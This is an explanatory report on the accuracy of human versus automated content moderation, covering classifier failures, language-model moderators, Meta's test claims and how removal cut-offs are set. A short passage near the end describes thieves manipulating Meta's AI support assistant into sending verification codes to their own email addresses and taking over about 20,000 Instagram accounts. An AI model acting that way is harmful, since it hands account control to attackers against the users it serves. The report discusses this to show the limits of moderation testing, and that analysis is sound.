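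Participants who worked alone leaned slightly towards merchants in the original disputes, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Five of the ten alterations moved their judgements significantly towards the merchant. Mentioning compensation raised the share choosing "support the merchant" by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 11.2 for a threat, 9.3 for a cited rule and 6.0 for extra, irrelevant text. Technical language also had a significant effect. Threats, cited rules and talk of compensation helped the merchant even when they came from the customer. One participant considered a merchant's threat "normal or official" but a customer's merely emotional.

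These results are hard to attribute to haste, because Li and colleagues advised participants to take a break after ten judgements a day, whereas Gray was making ten in under ten minutes.

The AI's suggestions reduced the effects of threats, compensation, technical language and length. In disputes with a threat, support for the customer was 12.1 points higher than among people working alone. But where a party cited a rule, support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher than among people working alone. A new bias also appeared in disputes where a party added a link, even though the link led nowhere. Participants seemed to assume that the AI had already checked such claims.

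The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves, using the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's volunteers. No group saw the same advice labelled as human, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of good advice from the effect of the word "AI". The evidence on links is also weak, because links had a significant effect with suggestions but not without them, which does not prove that the suggestions caused the difference. For both links and cited rules, the published test statistic does not match the published effect size, probably because of a copying error, although effects of the stated size would still be significant.

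### What machines learn from these labels

Having several people label each post can correct occasional slips. If three reviewers each make independent mistakes on 10% of posts, their majority verdict is wrong on only 2.8%. Voting does not correct a misreading or bias that all three share, and a classifier trained on their verdicts will learn it too.

Human mistakes also distort how moderation software is graded. If 10% of the human labels used for grading are wrong, software that is always right scores 90%, while software that copies every human mistake scores 100%. Results also depend on who does the labelling. Gordon and colleagues later built a system that lets moderators choose whose views a classifier should follow, and according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, this changed 14% of decisions about toxicity.

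Defenders of conventional labels reply that a platform needs to know whether a post breaks a written rule, not whether people find it toxic, and that the people who wrote the rule can settle what it means. On this view, an outvoted labeller may have misapplied the policy, and a small panel of experts is a better guide than a large crowd. The argument is strong when disagreement comes from slips and misreadings. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples of prohibited content in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if a labeller missed one. Labellers discussed tweets that had no majority verdict, and the lead author checked every tweet that anyone had called hateful. The kappa of 0.50 was calculated from the labels before those corrections, so the final labels are probably better.

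Even so, the author's check could not find hateful tweets that all three labellers had missed. Written rules also still need interpretation, since these labellers had training and a detailed policy but agreed only moderately. An expert panel can make the labels consistent by choosing one reading of an ambiguous post, which is reasonable when the aim is to enforce a company's policy. But that choice does not make the other reading a mistake, and a single final label hides how close the decision was. Some researchers therefore keep every labeller's answer. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests whether software can recognise the quarter of posts on which people's hate speech ratings differ most, so that it can pass them to a person.

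## Why automated systems make mistakes

Some of the software's mistakes come from the people who labelled its training examples. Others depend on whether it matches files, scores posts with a classifier or applies written rules with a language model.

### File matching

Cropping a banned picture or adding a caption can change so many digits of its perceptual hash that the software no longer finds a match. The platform can allow larger differences between hashes, but then the software starts to match unrelated pictures.

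Suppose each hash has 64 binary digits and the platform treats two hashes as a match if they differ in ten or fewer. If the digits were random, only about one pair of unrelated pictures in 100 million would match. But a platform that checks a billion uploads against a million banned files makes 10¹⁵ comparisons, so it would get about ten million false matches. Longer hashes make chance matches far rarer, but they help less with pictures that look alike, such as two photographs of the same flag.

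A match also does not show why someone posted the file. A video of a killing has the same hash whether a supporter of the killers shares it as propaganda or a journalist shares it as evidence. The purpose hardly matters for images of child sexual abuse, which are almost never acceptable to post, but for footage of wars and terrorist attacks the platform has to look at the caption and the account as well.

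### Classifiers and the words they rely on

A classifier learns which words and phrases tend to appear in posts that people have labelled as breaking a rule. If most of the training posts that contain a slur are hateful, the slur alone raises a post's score, even when the writer is quoting abuse to object to it.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests for this weakness. The researchers interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate, asked what moderation systems get wrong, and wrote 3,728 short English test cases based on the answers and on earlier research. About two-thirds are hateful. The other 1,165 resemble hate speech but are harmless, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful claim and calls it hurtful. Five people checked each case, and the researchers dropped any with an unclear label. They left out humour because the interviewees disagreed on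 when a joke is hateful.

In December 2020, HateCheck tested Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity and similar qualities. Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It rarely flagged harmless swearing, but it flagged 84% of the sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it. Of 133 sentences that negated a hateful statement, for instance by saying that no member of a group deserves to die, it classified only five correctly. Two classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, also failed on most of these sentences. SiftNinja, a commercial rival, did much better on them, but only because it flagged so little that it also missed 91% of the hateful cases.

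These percentages show which harmless posts were most at risk of being misclassified. Because the test consists of hard cases, they do not estimate how often Perspective went wrong on ordinary comments.

Commercial services that websites can use to screen posts still had similar problems in 2024. Between March and August that year, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of these services (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The table gives their results on two collections of real posts. Abuse in Civil Comments is mostly explicit, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults.

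| Service | Civil Comments: harmless posts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
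| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed a larger share of the hateful posts in SBIC than in Civil Comments. A post can be plainly racist without using a slur or naming a group, as when it claims that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. Part of the gap may also exist because the researchers kept only the Civil Comments posts on which all labellers had agreed, which made that collection easier to classify. Perspective had a further advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, had published the labels.

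To find out why the services failed, Hartmann and colleagues hid words in misclassified posts and measured how the hate score changed. Words that name a group, such as "gay" or "jews", raised the scores of harmless posts, while positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful ones. The researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors. Between 9% and 35% of the wrongly flagged posts, depending on the service, were neutral description, and another 6% to 9% were counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate. The researchers also judged that 2% to 13% of the posts counted as wrongly flagged were in fact hateful, so the reference label was probably wrong in those cases.

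Researchers will soon be unable to use Perspective for such tests or to rerun published results on the original service. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

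Two classifiers can have the same overall accuracy but make mistakes on different posts. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured this by training one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model, then ran them all on the same posts from four public collections.

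At least one version disagreed with the others on 34% of the posts. The 16 versions of a second classifier disagreed on 24%. Some of the disagreements were over posts that every human labeller had judged the same way, so ambiguous wording was not the only cause.

Gomez and colleagues compare this disagreement between versions of a classifier to a judge who decides 34% of cases by flipping a coin, but the comparison overstates the problem. The 34% includes posts on which 34 versions agreed and only one did not, and it can only grow as researchers add versions. For a platform that retrains its classifier once, the better figure is 8.3%, which is how often two randomly chosen versions disagreed. When versions disagreed on a post, typically about 86% gave one answer and 14% the other, whereas a fair coin would split them evenly.

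Even 8.3% would be a lot of posts on a large platform, but these were difficult tests. The published model used as the benchmark classified 83% of posts correctly in the collection it had been trained for, but only 58% to 68% in the other three. Both classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 model far smaller than today's language models. A classifier that performs well on ordinary posts would probably produce fewer borderline scores that a new seed could move across the decision threshold.

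A user cannot tell when a classifier's error depended on chance, because the deployed version gives the same post the same score every time. Only a comparison with versions that the company never deployed would reveal this.

### Language-model moderators

Language models distinguish hate from talk about hate better than the older classifiers did. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard, a Meta language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on Röttger and colleagues' test sentences. They used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and averaged it over the harmful and the harmless sentences. Llama Guard scored 0.84, compared with about 0.70 for Perspective, calculated from its 2020 results. The test sentences had been public for years, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

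The main experiment in the 2025 study used ten existing collections of labelled posts. Llama Guard scored 0.74, OpenAI's moderation service 0.77 and Google's ShieldGemma 0.61. SafePhi, which the researchers made by training Microsoft's Phi-4 on other posts from the same ten collections, scored 0.89. SafePhi lost its lead on unfamiliar material, scoring 0.52 on a separate collection of offensive tweets, where OpenAI's service scored 0.73.

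Some of the reference labels in this study are also doubtful. Machlovi and colleagues merged whole categories from the original collections into "unsafe", including tweets about the use of force at protests. One such tweet reported that police had fired more tear gas while a crowd called for peace. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard both classified it as safe, and the researchers counted that as a mistake.

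A better test of recent models is ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, whose posts and moderation labels are public. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled every post by hand, with two researchers judging each one and a third settling disagreements. They tested Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, along with the downloadable models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and published the results in September 2026. Each model received the full policy text. These are the results for 1,000 posts drawn at random:

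| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models found far more violations than Bluesky's mix of software and human moderators, but they also raised more false alarms. More than two-thirds of the posts that GPT-5.6 flagged were harmless. Only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so each recall figure is based on about 25 violations and could be off by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. Bluesky's recall may also be higher than the table shows. Bluesky had labelled six of the 1,000 posts, and if all six labels were correct, as its perfect precision implies, it found about 22% of the violations.

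None of the four models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations, including news media, universities and charities. This is encouraging for news reporting, although most such posts probably do not come close to breaking a rule.

The prompt strongly affected how many posts the models flagged. When they had only Bluesky's short descriptions of each type of harm, they flagged far more random posts than the human labellers did. Adding detailed rules about what counts and what is exempt roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Yet 95% to 96% of individual decisions stayed the same from one prompt to another, because nearly all posts are harmless and a prompt can halve the flags by changing only a few decisions in every hundred.

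The kinds of mistakes also depend on the model. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost everything, while a version further trained on worked reasoning had a much more balanced mix of errors. GPT-5.4-mini flagged too little and missed nearly a fifth of harmful content. A platform that upgrades its model but keeps the same prompt may therefore get a different mix of mistakes.

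Models apply vague rules differently. In the Bluesky test, Gemma 4 often labelled posts "rude" that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. When the researchers asked for reasons, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions to it.

Models do not always apply the exceptions stated in a rule. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models one narrow rule at a time. One rule covered offensive wording but exempted mild, joking or quoted words, and the models often flagged those words anyway. Another rule covered only the author's harmful intent. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 caught 33% of the posts that broke this rule and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 25%. Both were still more than 90% accurate overall because such posts were rare.

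Those recall figures are less reliable than they look. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each post on six qualities, such as how approving its tone was, and used a formula to turn the scores into labels, rather than having people label all the posts under each rule. In a check against an existing human-labelled collection, the intent labels matched 75% of the time. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be errors by GPT-4.1.

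Nearly all of this research tests a model by itself on a fixed set of posts. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, found that only four of 14 sources on moderation and abuse covered speed, cost or efficiency. Evidence from live systems is scarce, partly because publishing details of how they work could help people evade them.

### Whether written rules are enough

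Platforms have made their rules more precise over the years, partly to make enforcement predictable. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that language models undo some of that precision. They draw on legal theory, in which a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, settles in advance what is forbidden, while a standard, such as a ban on reckless driving, leaves the judgement to whoever enforces it. Facebook's hate speech policy has moved from standards towards rules, but a language model's decisions depend on so many details of context that its enforcement resembles applying a standard. Keydar and colleagues call the result "rules by the millions", tiny rules that nobody wrote down and users cannot look up.

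The Bluesky test gives this some support. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the parts of the policy behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Gemma 4 cited only half of the policy's 177 rules. But many of the others may not have applied to any of the posts, and the reasons a model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, that moderation involves more than applying written rules. Moderators also discuss hard cases, hear appeals and adjust their reading of the rules as a community's language changes. If volunteers hand these decisions to a model, they lose the practice that taught them what their own rules meant, and they may start to rewrite the rules so that the model can follow them. The moderators' prompt is also only one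 layer of the model's instructions, and the model is supposed to give priority to its developer's. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only help people decide, partly because a model cannot take responsibility for a removal.

Defenders of the method can answer that better instructions produce better decisions. In the Bluesky test, detailed rules brought the models closer to human judgement, and examples of past decisions worked about as well. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the written rules with such examples, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.60 with the rules, although this took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. A community could therefore use past decisions to pass on some of the judgement it finds hard to put into words.

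This reply partly works for accuracy, but even with the full policy, Gemini 3.5 still missed a third of the violations, and nearly half of its flags were wrong. The reply also does not address who decides what a rule means, which matters most in forums run by volunteers. On a platform like Facebook, contractors already enforce rules they did not write and have little discretion to interpret, so replacing them with a model removes much less deliberation.

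### Repeated and scattered errors

Human and automated mistakes also differ in how they spread. If 10,000 people share the same harmless news photograph, and reviewers working separately each have a 5% chance of removing it by mistake, about 500 copies will be removed. If a classifier misreads the photograph, all 10,000 will be removed. This can happen even if the classifier's average error rate across different photographs is also 5%.

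A second check catches fewer errors when the first was made by software, because running the same classifier again gives the same score, while another human reviewer will often catch a colleague's mistake. Reviewers can share a misreading too, but they rarely apply it as uniformly as software does. People who try to evade moderation take advantage of this uniformity, since a disguise that gets one post past the software will usually work for other posts.

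In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, which shows how quickly automated errors can add up. Meta had made about 570,000 wrongful removals a day in the previous quarter, and at that rate the bug would have added at least as many each day it lasted. Meta disclosed the bug in March 2026 but did not say how long it had lasted or which posts it had affected. Human reviewers could cause a similar jump only if thousands of them started making extra mistakes at the same time.

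The same error can also affect many websites when they rely on the same service. Perspective alone handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. A harmless phrase that Perspective scored as toxic could be flagged on all of their sites.

Once someone notices that an automated system is repeating an error, the company can correct the fault, find the affected posts in its records and restore them together. Human reviewers' mistakes are harder to repair because the company has to find them one at a time.

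## Machines and human reviewers tested against each other

In a fair comparison, people and software judge the same posts, and both are graded against reference labels that neither produced. Few published comparisons do this. Platforms can test software against their real reviewers but disclose little about their methods. Outside researchers disclose much more but rarely have access to reviewers, so they tend to substitute their own judgement or a platform's past decisions.

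### Meta's tests

In March 2026, Meta said that its new enforcement systems had, in early tests, caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, while making mistakes at a rate more than 60% lower. It also said that the systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and helped to cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. The scam and celebrity figures show the benefit of using software to check content that people had not checked, but they do not compare the accuracy of software and reviewers on the same cases.

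The solicitation result may have the same problem. If software and reviewers judged the same posts, the software could have caught twice as many violations only if the reviewers missed at least half of them. The software may instead have examined more posts. Meta did not explain which it was, how many posts it tested, who decided the right answers or what it counted as a mistake.

In November 2026 Meta gave a broader and much smaller figure. In a statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, the company said its latest tests showed that the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, which is close to Meta's worldwide average for people and software together. Software that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer wrongful removals would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. The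 wrongful share of removals would fall from 10% to about 8%, a real but modest improvement.

One announcement reported a cut of more than 60% for one type of violation, and the other reported an average cut of 13% across all types. That average could include types on which the software does worse than people, but the two figures don't establish this, because the tests took place at different times and perhaps with different systems.

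Meta also credits language models with the fall in adult nudity on Facebook between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. This is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group, and the planned change in how Meta measures prevalence could account for part of it. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. Both explanations may be correct, but if outside events can raise the prevalence of violent content by about a third, they could also have helped lower the prevalence of nudity.

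### Tests against professional reviewers

The most detailed published test of machines against professional reviewers concerns brand safety, the practice of keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers want to avoid. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Reviewers and six models judged up to the first minute of each video. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in the category.

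| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for all the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

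Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 0.91, against 0.98 for human reviewers, but it wrongly flagged far more videos. The precision and recall figures imply that, of the 677 videos that did not belong in their category, reviewers flagged about 15 and Gemini about 150. The models' results also looked better because 55% of the videos in the test did belong. If only 5% belonged, Gemini would flag about 49 of every 1,000 videos correctly and more than 200 wrongly, while reviewers would flag about 48 correctly and 20 wrongly. Flash-Lite cost about one thirty-fifth as much as the reviewers, but that figure excludes the time people would spend correcting its false flags.

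Some of the models' errors came from classifying videos by individual words without their context. All six put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category, and two also put a lawn care video called "grass dealer" there.

The reviewers also had an advantage, because the reference labels came from their reviews. A senior colleague scored the reviewers by checking a sample of their decisions. Where nobody checked, a reviewer's mistake counted as the right answer, and a model that disagreed with it was marked wrong. The senior colleague overruled some decisions. For example, one reviewer had not classified a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as concerning death or injury, though all six models had.

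Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services, but they published their dataset. Their results apply less to platform rules, because a video of people drinking beer may put off an advertiser without breaking any rule. The models they tested are also several generations old, so 0.91 is a poor estimate of what a platform could achieve in late 2026.

Pinterest has a better source of reference labels, a "golden set" of posts labelled by policy experts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company grades both its human reviewers and its language models against this set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's language-model labeller cost roughly 95% less than human reviewers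 and came within about 3.2% of them on accuracy and about 0.5% on F1.

Dobi and colleagues call this "on par with human review", but both figures are relative differences, and Pinterest keeps many of the underlying numbers confidential. If reviewers were right 95% of the time, an accuracy 3.2% lower would be about 92%, and errors would rise from 5% to 8% of posts, an increase of 60%. Human reviewers seem to have performed slightly better, since even a panel of three models closed most but not all of the gap with a single reviewer. The choice of model also mattered, with double-digit differences in recall between individual models.

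Pinterest uses these labels only to estimate how much rule-breaking content people see, so a wrong label does not remove anyone's post. When experts rechecked the model's false positives, they usually found material that came close to breaking the policy. These mistakes do less damage to a prevalence estimate than they would do to users if the labels were used to remove posts, because permitted posts would be taken down.

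### Tests on Bluesky

Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, which lets outsiders compare them with a model's. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, intolerant or threatening and on random unlabelled posts. For rudeness, two of the researchers also judged 520 labelled posts and 786 random ones.

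The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators about rudeness on 84% to 91% of posts. The moderators and the two researchers agreed with one another on 83% to 92%. A model therefore disagreed with a moderator about as often as another person would. This is good evidence that the models can stand in for a person on this task, but not that they are more accurate, because the comparison had no definitive standard for which posts were rude.

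Chou and colleagues then looked only at posts on which all the human judgements matched. The models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts and did not flag 91% to 96% of the others. On intolerance and threats, they almost never flagged a harmless post, but recall, the share of offending posts caught, was as low as 72%. No model was best at all three tasks.

GPT-5's results are partly due to other software. Chou and colleagues used GPT-5 through Microsoft, which runs a filter that blocks some harmful text. The filter blocked 255 posts in the threat test, and they counted each block as a "yes" from GPT-5. They also limited the test to English posts that were not replies and had no pictures, links or mentions of other users. Only about 7% of the posts in their initial sample met these conditions, which exclude many of the cases in which a moderator needs context.

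Majumdar and colleagues used newer models and included pictures. Gemini 3.5 did much better than Bluesky's own system on random posts, but this doesn't show that it outperformed human moderators. Software from a company called Hive assigns six of the nine labels in the test, including those for pornography, nudity and self-harm. People assign only the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Moderators may also never have seen the violations that Bluesky missed, so its low score mainly shows how little content the whole system reaches.

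A second set contained 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled moderated ones. The researchers judged 34.6% of them to be violations, and Gemini 3.5 found 87% of those. Bluesky necessarily scored zero because the set included only posts it had left alone. The result suggests that a platform could find many more violations by running a current model over such posts, but it does not show how the model's judgement compares with a moderator's.

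The closest result came from a test on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where Gemini 3.5 scored 0.92 and Bluesky 0.91. The researchers considered about 163 of these posts harmless. The published figures imply that Gemini would also have flagged about 110 of the harmless posts, leaving roughly 50 unflagged, and would have missed about 25 violations. Gemini would therefore have made fewer errors than Bluesky overall, but it would have repeated most of Bluesky's wrongful labels.

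Models appear far less accurate when they are judged against ordinary people's opinions and given no detailed policy. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, rated 1.25 million comments from news sites. It flagged 65.1% of the comments that crowd workers had labelled toxic and 18.8% of the rest. These rates imply that the crowd labelled about 8% of the comments toxic, whereas Haiku flagged 22%. More than three-quarters of Haiku's flags were therefore on comments the crowd considered acceptable.

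### What Meta's employees describe

Meta gave its November figures in reply to employees who had described its AI moderation very differently to the Guardian. According to Harrison Dupré's summary of the report of 25 November 2026, they said that the AI systems often failed to understand nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that people affected by a bad decision found it harder to get it corrected. One insider had tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. Others said the staff cuts had left "skeleton teams".

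Meta also called claims of political bias "baseless" and said that users could appeal.

The employees saw the system up close, and their account contains details that an average error rate would hide. But it is anonymous, includes no error rates, and comes from people whose colleagues were losing their jobs to the software. One outside count is consistent with their account. According to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. However, the group counts only the cases it learns of and does not separate decisions by software from decisions by people.

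Meta's average precision did not fall in the first half of 2026, which is evidence against a general collapse during that period but does not settle the employees' complaint. The average could stay the same if wrongful removals rose in a few languages or during an election but fell for spam.

Some of the staff losses may have had little to do with tests of moderation software. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes a company-wide plan from January 2026 in which executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May and called off planning for a second round in November. By then, internal data suggested that AI agents were not raising productivity as much as the company had hoped. Those agents were meant for office work across the company, so their results are not evidence about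 moderation. But the plan suggests that Meta was considering deep cuts before it knew how well AI would do the work.

### From "better on average" to "better overall"

Even if Meta's 13% figure is accurate, its meaning depends on which human reviewers the software was compared with. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 labelled posts about as well as moderators with light training, but less well than experienced ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, but whether a model beats humans in such a test still depends on which reviewers take part. Meta has not said whether its baseline was contractors with seconds for each post or specialists with more time. If staff cuts leave the remaining reviewers more rushed, the software will also look better by comparison without having improved.

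Whether software is more accurate than human review also depends on how many people review each post. If one reviewer is wrong on 10% of posts, software that makes 13% fewer mistakes is wrong on 8.7%. A majority vote of three such reviewers is wrong on only 2.8% if their mistakes are independent. Three reviewers cost three times as much as one, but a company could still use them instead of the software.

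The mix of easy and hard cases can also reverse a result. In this invented test, the software makes 13% fewer mistakes overall:

| | 900 easy posts | 100 hard posts | All 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' mistakes | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Software's mistakes | 27 | 38 | 65 |

On the hard posts, the software makes 27% more mistakes than the reviewers. If half of the posts were hard and the error rates stayed the same, the software would make 205 mistakes and the reviewers 175. The share of hard posts matters particularly at Meta, where older software already handled many of the easy decisions and language models are now taking over cases that it left to people. Differences in that share could also explain how Meta and its employees can both be right, since staff who deal with complaints see a much larger share of hard cases than a test of typical posts would include.

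Researchers often remove hard cases without meaning to. Chou and colleagues kept only the posts on which everyone agreed, which made the reference labels more reliable but also made the test easier. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by testing models separately on decisions that Reddit moderators disputed and on those they did not.

Even separate scores would not settle who is right about a disputed post. Majumdar and colleagues collected the Bluesky posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed, and two researchers independently chose the better decision for each. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. On such posts, software that appears to make fewer mistakes than people may only agree more often with whoever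 wrote the reference labels.

Outsiders could check much of this if they had the test posts. Levi and colleagues share theirs with researchers, as do Majumdar and colleagues, but Meta has published no test set for either of its 2026 claims. Gabani found that several accounts of live moderation systems appear only in industry posts and incident write-ups. Companies have some reason for secrecy, but Meta also has a commercial interest in the result. Hutchinson argues that Meta wants to show its AI can replace staff so that it can sell the same technology to other businesses.

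A test on old posts also leaves out people who change their behaviour to fool the system. Hutchinson describes how thieves took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send verification codes to a different email address. The assistant was not a moderation system, and Meta says it has fixed the fault. But a language-model moderator also reads text written by the people it is supposed to stop, and an average error rate on ordinary posts would not measure how easily those people could mislead it.

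## Setting the cut-off: wrongful removals against missed violations

In March 2026, Meta said that in early tests its new systems had caught more adult sexual solicitation than its review teams while making fewer mistakes. Improving both requires a better model. With its existing model, a platform can usually reduce wrongful removals only by missing more violations, and catch more violations only by wrongly removing more posts. It makes that choice by setting the cut-off, the score above which the software acts on a post.

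### One classifier, three cut-offs

Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 posts, of which 3,000 break the rules. This invented table shows what happens at three different cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 950 | 50 | 2,050 | 95% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1,650 | 350 | 1,350 | 82.5% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2,350 | 1,650 | 650 | 59% | 78% |

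Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 700 more violations and adds 300 wrongful removals. Lowering it again, to 0.2, catches another 700 but adds 1,300 wrongful removals, because posts with lower scores are less likely to be violations.

The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, *w* the cost of a wrongful removal and *m* the cost of a missed violation. If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*w*. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is *pm*. Removal is better when

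(1 − *p*)*w* < *pm*, which rearranges to *p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*).

If a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A platform might use this cut-off for threats of violence, and it would then remove some posts that are probably harmless. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the cut-off is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, which might suit mild insults in a political argument.

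The table is consistent with the rule. If each missed violation counts as four penalty points and each wrongful removal as one, the totals from top to bottom are 8,250, 5,750 and 4,250, so a cut-off of 0.2 has the lowest total. If each wrongful removal counts as nine points and each missed violation as one, the totals are 2,500, 4,500 and 15,500, so 0.9 has the lowest.

The two costs can vary from post to post. A violation that a million people will see does more harm than one that ten people will see, so a platform could use a lower cut-off for posts that are spreading fast. Milder actions also justify lower cut-offs. Suppose that hiding a post prevents 80% of the harm of a violation, but hiding a harmless post does 20% of the damage of deleting it. If *w* and *m* are equal, the platform should hide posts when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8 and delete them when *p* is above 0.8.

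### Scores that do not match real frequencies

The cut-off rule depends on the probability that a post violates policy, and a classifier's score is not always an accurate estimate of it. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 violate policy. If only 60% of the posts scored at 0.9 violate policy, a platform that set its cut-off at 0.9 to protect harmless posts would wrongly remove 40% of the posts at that score.

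Language models' scores often don't match the actual chance of a violation. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine models that screen users' prompts and chatbots' replies. Across 12 benchmarks, the models tended to be overconfident, and their scores were especially unreliable on prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. One remedy that worked was temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of a score's odds by a constant chosen from labelled examples. A constant of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75. Recalibration helps a platform set its cut-off correctly, but it keeps posts in the same order, so the model does not get better at telling violations from harmless posts.

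On ordinary tweets, the main limit was how well classifiers could tell hateful tweets from others. Tonneau and colleagues tested the best available classifier for each of eight languages on a representative sample of one day's tweets. No cut-off gave both high precision and high recall. The highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones, but only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so removing that 3.2% would mean about 21 wrongful removals for every correct one. The scores were still useful for deciding which tweets people should check first.

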